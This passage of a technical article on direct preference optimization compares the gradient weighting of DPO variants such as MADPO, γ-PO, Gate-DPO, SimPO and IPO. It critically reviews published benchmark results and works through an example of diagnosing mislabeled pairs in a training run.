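Rho's own method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and measures the difference $r$ between its scores for the two responses. It multiplies each pair's loss by a fixed weight

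$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,r)}{\sigma(r)}$$

where $c$ is above 1 for subtle preferences and below 1 for clear ones. The coefficient is $w\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. If the label contradicts the reward model's scores strongly enough, $w$ is simply 1.

The adjustment is small. If $c$ ranges from 0.5 to 2, $w$ stays between 0.83 and 1.21 for every pair whose label agrees with the reward model. For very clear preferences, the formula brings $w$ back towards 1 unless $c$ falls to zero, although Rho writes that $w$ settles at a small value. Since $w$ doesn't change during training, learning on a pair fades at the same margin as under DPO. Rho reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts beat β-DPO by about 5 percent at standard sampling temperatures. The method requires the extra step of training a reward model.

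γ-PO gives each pair its own target margin. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, raise the target for pairs with large current margins and lower it for pairs with small ones. The coefficient is $\beta\,\sigma(\delta_i - m)$, where $\delta_i$ is the pair's target. They regard small margins as a sign of ambiguous labels, so the method moves weight towards pairs the model already orders well. That may help with noisy labels, but it also takes weight from hard pairs with correct ones.

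### Gate-DPO and the rejected response

Mouiche and Bahi designed Gate-DPO for runs in which the chosen response loses probability along with the rejected one. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$m_g = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - g\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right], \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

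Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate $g$ is 0.92 at $s = 0.15$, 0.5 at 0.10 and 0.08 at 0.05. Training treats $g$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the coefficient is $\beta\,\sigma(-m_g)$ for the chosen response and $g$ times that for the rejected one.

The gate therefore weakens the push on an already improbable response and makes learning on the pair fade later. Suppose a gap of 60 nats comes entirely from the fall in the rejected response's log-probability. Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response's coefficient is 0.00025. With a gate of 0.5, it is 0.0047, or 19 times as large.

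With Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 11.90 nats without the gate and rose by 1.17 nats with it. The chosen response gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and the gate slowed the coefficient's decay in seven.

Cal-DPO, a simpler change, achieved much of the same effect without a gate. It adds a term that pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets, and it raised the chosen response's log-probability by 1.03 nats in the same Pythia test. The gate also depends on a well-chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.03 and longer supervised fine-tuning beforehand, the gate barely activated on Pythia-410M, and the chosen response's log-probability fell by 5.42 nats.

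The evidence that the gated models give better responses is weaker. Each of the 32 comparisons by AI judges used only 30 prompts. If each prompt counts as one observation, the standard error of a win rate is about 9 percentage points, so most of the gated models' win rates are individually consistent with no difference. The comparisons also shared prompts and models, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement among 32 separate experiments would be.

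### The coefficients side by side

The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ unless it gives another value, so its columns are gaps of 0, 30 and 60 nats. $m$ always means the margin under plain DPO.

| Option | Coefficient | $m = 0$ | $m = 3$ | $m = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, also with early stopping | $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | 0.050 | 0.0047 | 0.00025 |
| DPO with $\beta = 0.05$ | $0.05\,\sigma(-0.05h)$ | 0.025 | 0.0091 | 0.0024 |
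| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\beta(\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon)$ | 0.045 | −0.0003 | −0.0048 |
| Target margin, $\delta = 1$ | $\beta\,\sigma(\delta-m)$ | 0.073 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| Hinge, $c = 4$ | $\beta$ below $c$, then 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau-2\tau^2h$ | 0.100 | −0.500 | −1.100 |
| β-DPO, batch value 0.15 | $0.15\,\sigma(-0.15h)$ | 0.075 | 0.0016 | 0.00002 |
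| MADPO, $w = 0.86$ | $w\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | 0.043 | 0.0041 | 0.0002 |
| γ-PO, targets 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | $\beta\,\sigma(\delta_i-m)$ | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.0011 |
| Gate-DPO, $g = 0.5$, chosen response | $\beta\,\sigma(-m_g)$ | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.0047 |
| Gate-DPO, $g = 0.5$, rejected response | $g\beta\,\sigma(-m_g)$ | 0.025 | 0.0091 | 0.0024 |

The Gate-DPO rows apply when the whole gap comes from the rejected response. IPO's large negative values are for pairs whose gap has exceeded its target of 5 nats, which should be rare in an IPO run.

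### Does bounding the margin improve the model?

Xu and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using each loss with five random seeds. They tested the models on IFEval, which uses rules to check whether a response follows instructions. The table gives mean scores in percent and standard deviations across seeds.

| Loss | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
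|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 60.6 ± 0.8 | 71.9 ± 0.6 |
| DPO with smoothing (cDPO) | 64.1 ± 0.7 | 59.8 ± 0.4 | 70.6 ± 0.5 |
| IPO | 64.2 ± 0.7 | 59.7 ± 0.6 | 70.3 ± 1.4 |
| SimPO | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 60.9 ± 0.2 | 73.9 ± 1.4 |
| SimPO with smoothing | 66.8 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.4 | 76.5 ± 0.3 |
| Huber loss, no reference | 66.4 ± 0.3 | 60.8 ± 0.3 | 76.1 ± 0.9 |

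Bounding the margin alone did not improve DPO. Smoothing lowered the score on all three models, and on DeepSeek and Ministral the drop was larger than seed noise would readily explain. IPO also scored lower than DPO on all three, but only the DeepSeek difference was clearly larger than the noise, and only by a little.

SimPO clearly outperforms DPO on DeepSeek and Ministral, but its 0.3-point lead on Qwen is within the noise. Adding smoothing to SimPO improved it by 2.6 points on Ministral ($p = 0.013$) and 0.5 on Qwen ($p = 0.047$). The 0.3-point gain on DeepSeek is within the noise ($p = 0.36$).

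Xu and colleagues suggest that smoothing hurts DPO because the frozen reference model already bounds the margins. This explanation conflicts with their own result that DPO's margin grows without limit on clean data.

They credit the gain with SimPO to the finite resting point, which is also doubtful. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so with their settings of $\beta = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a target margin of 0.5, the resting point is a gap of about 30 nats per token. To reach it, the rejected response's typical token would need a probability below $10^{-13}$. At a more realistic gap of 2 nats per token, smoothing reduces the coefficient by only about a tenth. If the loss ran as printed, the gain probably came from another setting, such as the target margin, which they list as 1.0, not 0.5, for ordinary SimPO.

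The difference in units may also explain why the gaps in the smoothing test were 21 to 36 times the predicted values. A measured gap of 832 nats is plausible as a total over a few hundred tokens, but not as an average per token. Accuracy in that test stayed between 49 and 52 percent for every $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.2.

Sun and colleagues provide a second comparison, on preference pairs that a reward model labelled. The table shows raw win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. They call the smoothed loss rDPO.

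| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.7 | 20.2 | 65.8 | 31.8 |
| DPO with smoothing | 43.7 | 20.9 | 65.9 | 33.3 |
| IPO | 35.9 | 19.3 | 57.2 | 25.4 |
| β-DPO | 44.0 | 20.6 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| SimPO | 46.6 | 30.8 | 64.5 | 28.2 |
| SimPO with γ-PO | 48.7 | 33.0 | 65.9 | 34.3 |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.5 points, so smoothing and β-DPO are indistinguishable from DPO here. On Arena-Hard, smoothing raised Qwen's score from 54.3 to 65.2 percent but changed the other three models' scores by less than 2 points. IPO again trailed DPO. γ-PO improved on SimPO with every model, but only the 6.1-point gain on Qwen is large compared with the standard error. The standard errors reflect the choice of prompts, not the variation between training seeds.

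The most recent comparison is by Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They didn't develop β-DPO, γ-PO or SimPO, but they do propose a competing method. They trained two Llama models on HelpSteer3 and used a reward model to compare their responses with those of a DPO model. The table shows win rates in percent on 800 prompts, with 95 percent intervals. A rate of 50 means no difference from DPO.

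| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Target margin set by annotated preference strength | 50.6 (47.2–53.9) | 54.8 (51.4–58.2) |
| γ-PO applied to DPO | 54.6 (51.3–57.9) | 49.8 (46.4–53.2) |
| β-DPO | 24.5 (21.6–27.6) | 8.7 (6.8–10.7) |
| SimPO | 51.2 (47.7–54.8) | 58.9 (55.6–62.4) |
| Khorasani and colleagues' method | 61.5 (58.1–64.8) | 65.3 (62.0–68.6) |

β-DPO failed badly, and its responses from the 8B model were more than twice as long as DPO's. An unsuitable threshold or scaling constant could cause such a failure, since Khorasani and colleagues didn't retune every baseline exhaustively. The target margin helped only the larger model, and γ-PO only the smaller one.

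Their own method divides each response's log-ratio by its length, sets target margins from annotated preference strength, and learns a scale for each prompt. Without the learned scale, the 8B model's win rate falls from 65.3 to 56.6 percent. Learning the scale requires five additional training runs. All the results come from one seed, and the intervals don't include variation between seeds, so a difference of a few points, such as the one from adding target margins, might disappear in a repeat run.

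Across the three studies, SimPO has the best record against DPO among the established alternatives, but its advantage varies by model. Besides changing the weighting, SimPO removes the reference model and averages log-probabilities over response length, so its results don't show that a different decay curve would help DPO.

### A worked choice

Suppose a run with $\beta = 0.1$ has finished its first epoch, and a random sample of 500 training pairs has the following margins.

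| Quantile | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −2.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Gap in nats | −25 | 4 | 18 | 36 | 65 |
| Gradient weight | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.027 | 0.0015 |

Interpolating between the quantiles gives a mean weight of about 0.27, more than half the starting value. The run as a whole hasn't saturated, so there is little reason to add a target margin or lower $\beta$. The quarter of pairs with the lowest margins supplies about 70 percent of the total weight, so their quality is the main concern.

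The developer has judges relabel the 100 lowest pairs and 100 random pairs without seeing the original labels. They reverse 35 labels in the first group and 9 in the second. Mislabeled pairs in the lowest fifth of the data therefore make up about 7 percent of all pairs, which is most of the estimated 9 percent that are mislabeled overall.

Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.09$ would match that error rate but wouldn't solve the problem. At a margin of −2.5, it would lower the coefficient only from 0.092 to 0.083. It would also start narrowing the gap of every pair with a margin above 2.3, about two fifths of the sample.

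Correcting the labels is a better use of effort. The developer has the lowest fifth of the training set judged again, swaps the labels on the wrong pairs or removes those pairs, and restarts from the original model with $\beta = 0.1$. To see whether the gain exceeds the variation between seeds, the developer can train on the old and corrected datasets with three seeds each and compare responses from several checkpoints.

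The average `rewards/chosen` in this run is −0.2, so chosen responses have lost only 2 nats of log-probability and Gate-DPO has little to correct. Gate-DPO would be worth testing if the average were −1.2 and other good answers were also becoming less probable.

The choice would be different if the labels were sound, the median margin were 4.5 and the policy still ranked many pairs wrongly. If the reference model ranks a pair wrongly by 40 nats, the pair's weight at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.018 by the time the policy starts to rank it correctly. At $\beta = 0.03$ the weight at that point would be 0.23, so a new run with that value would be the first thing to try.
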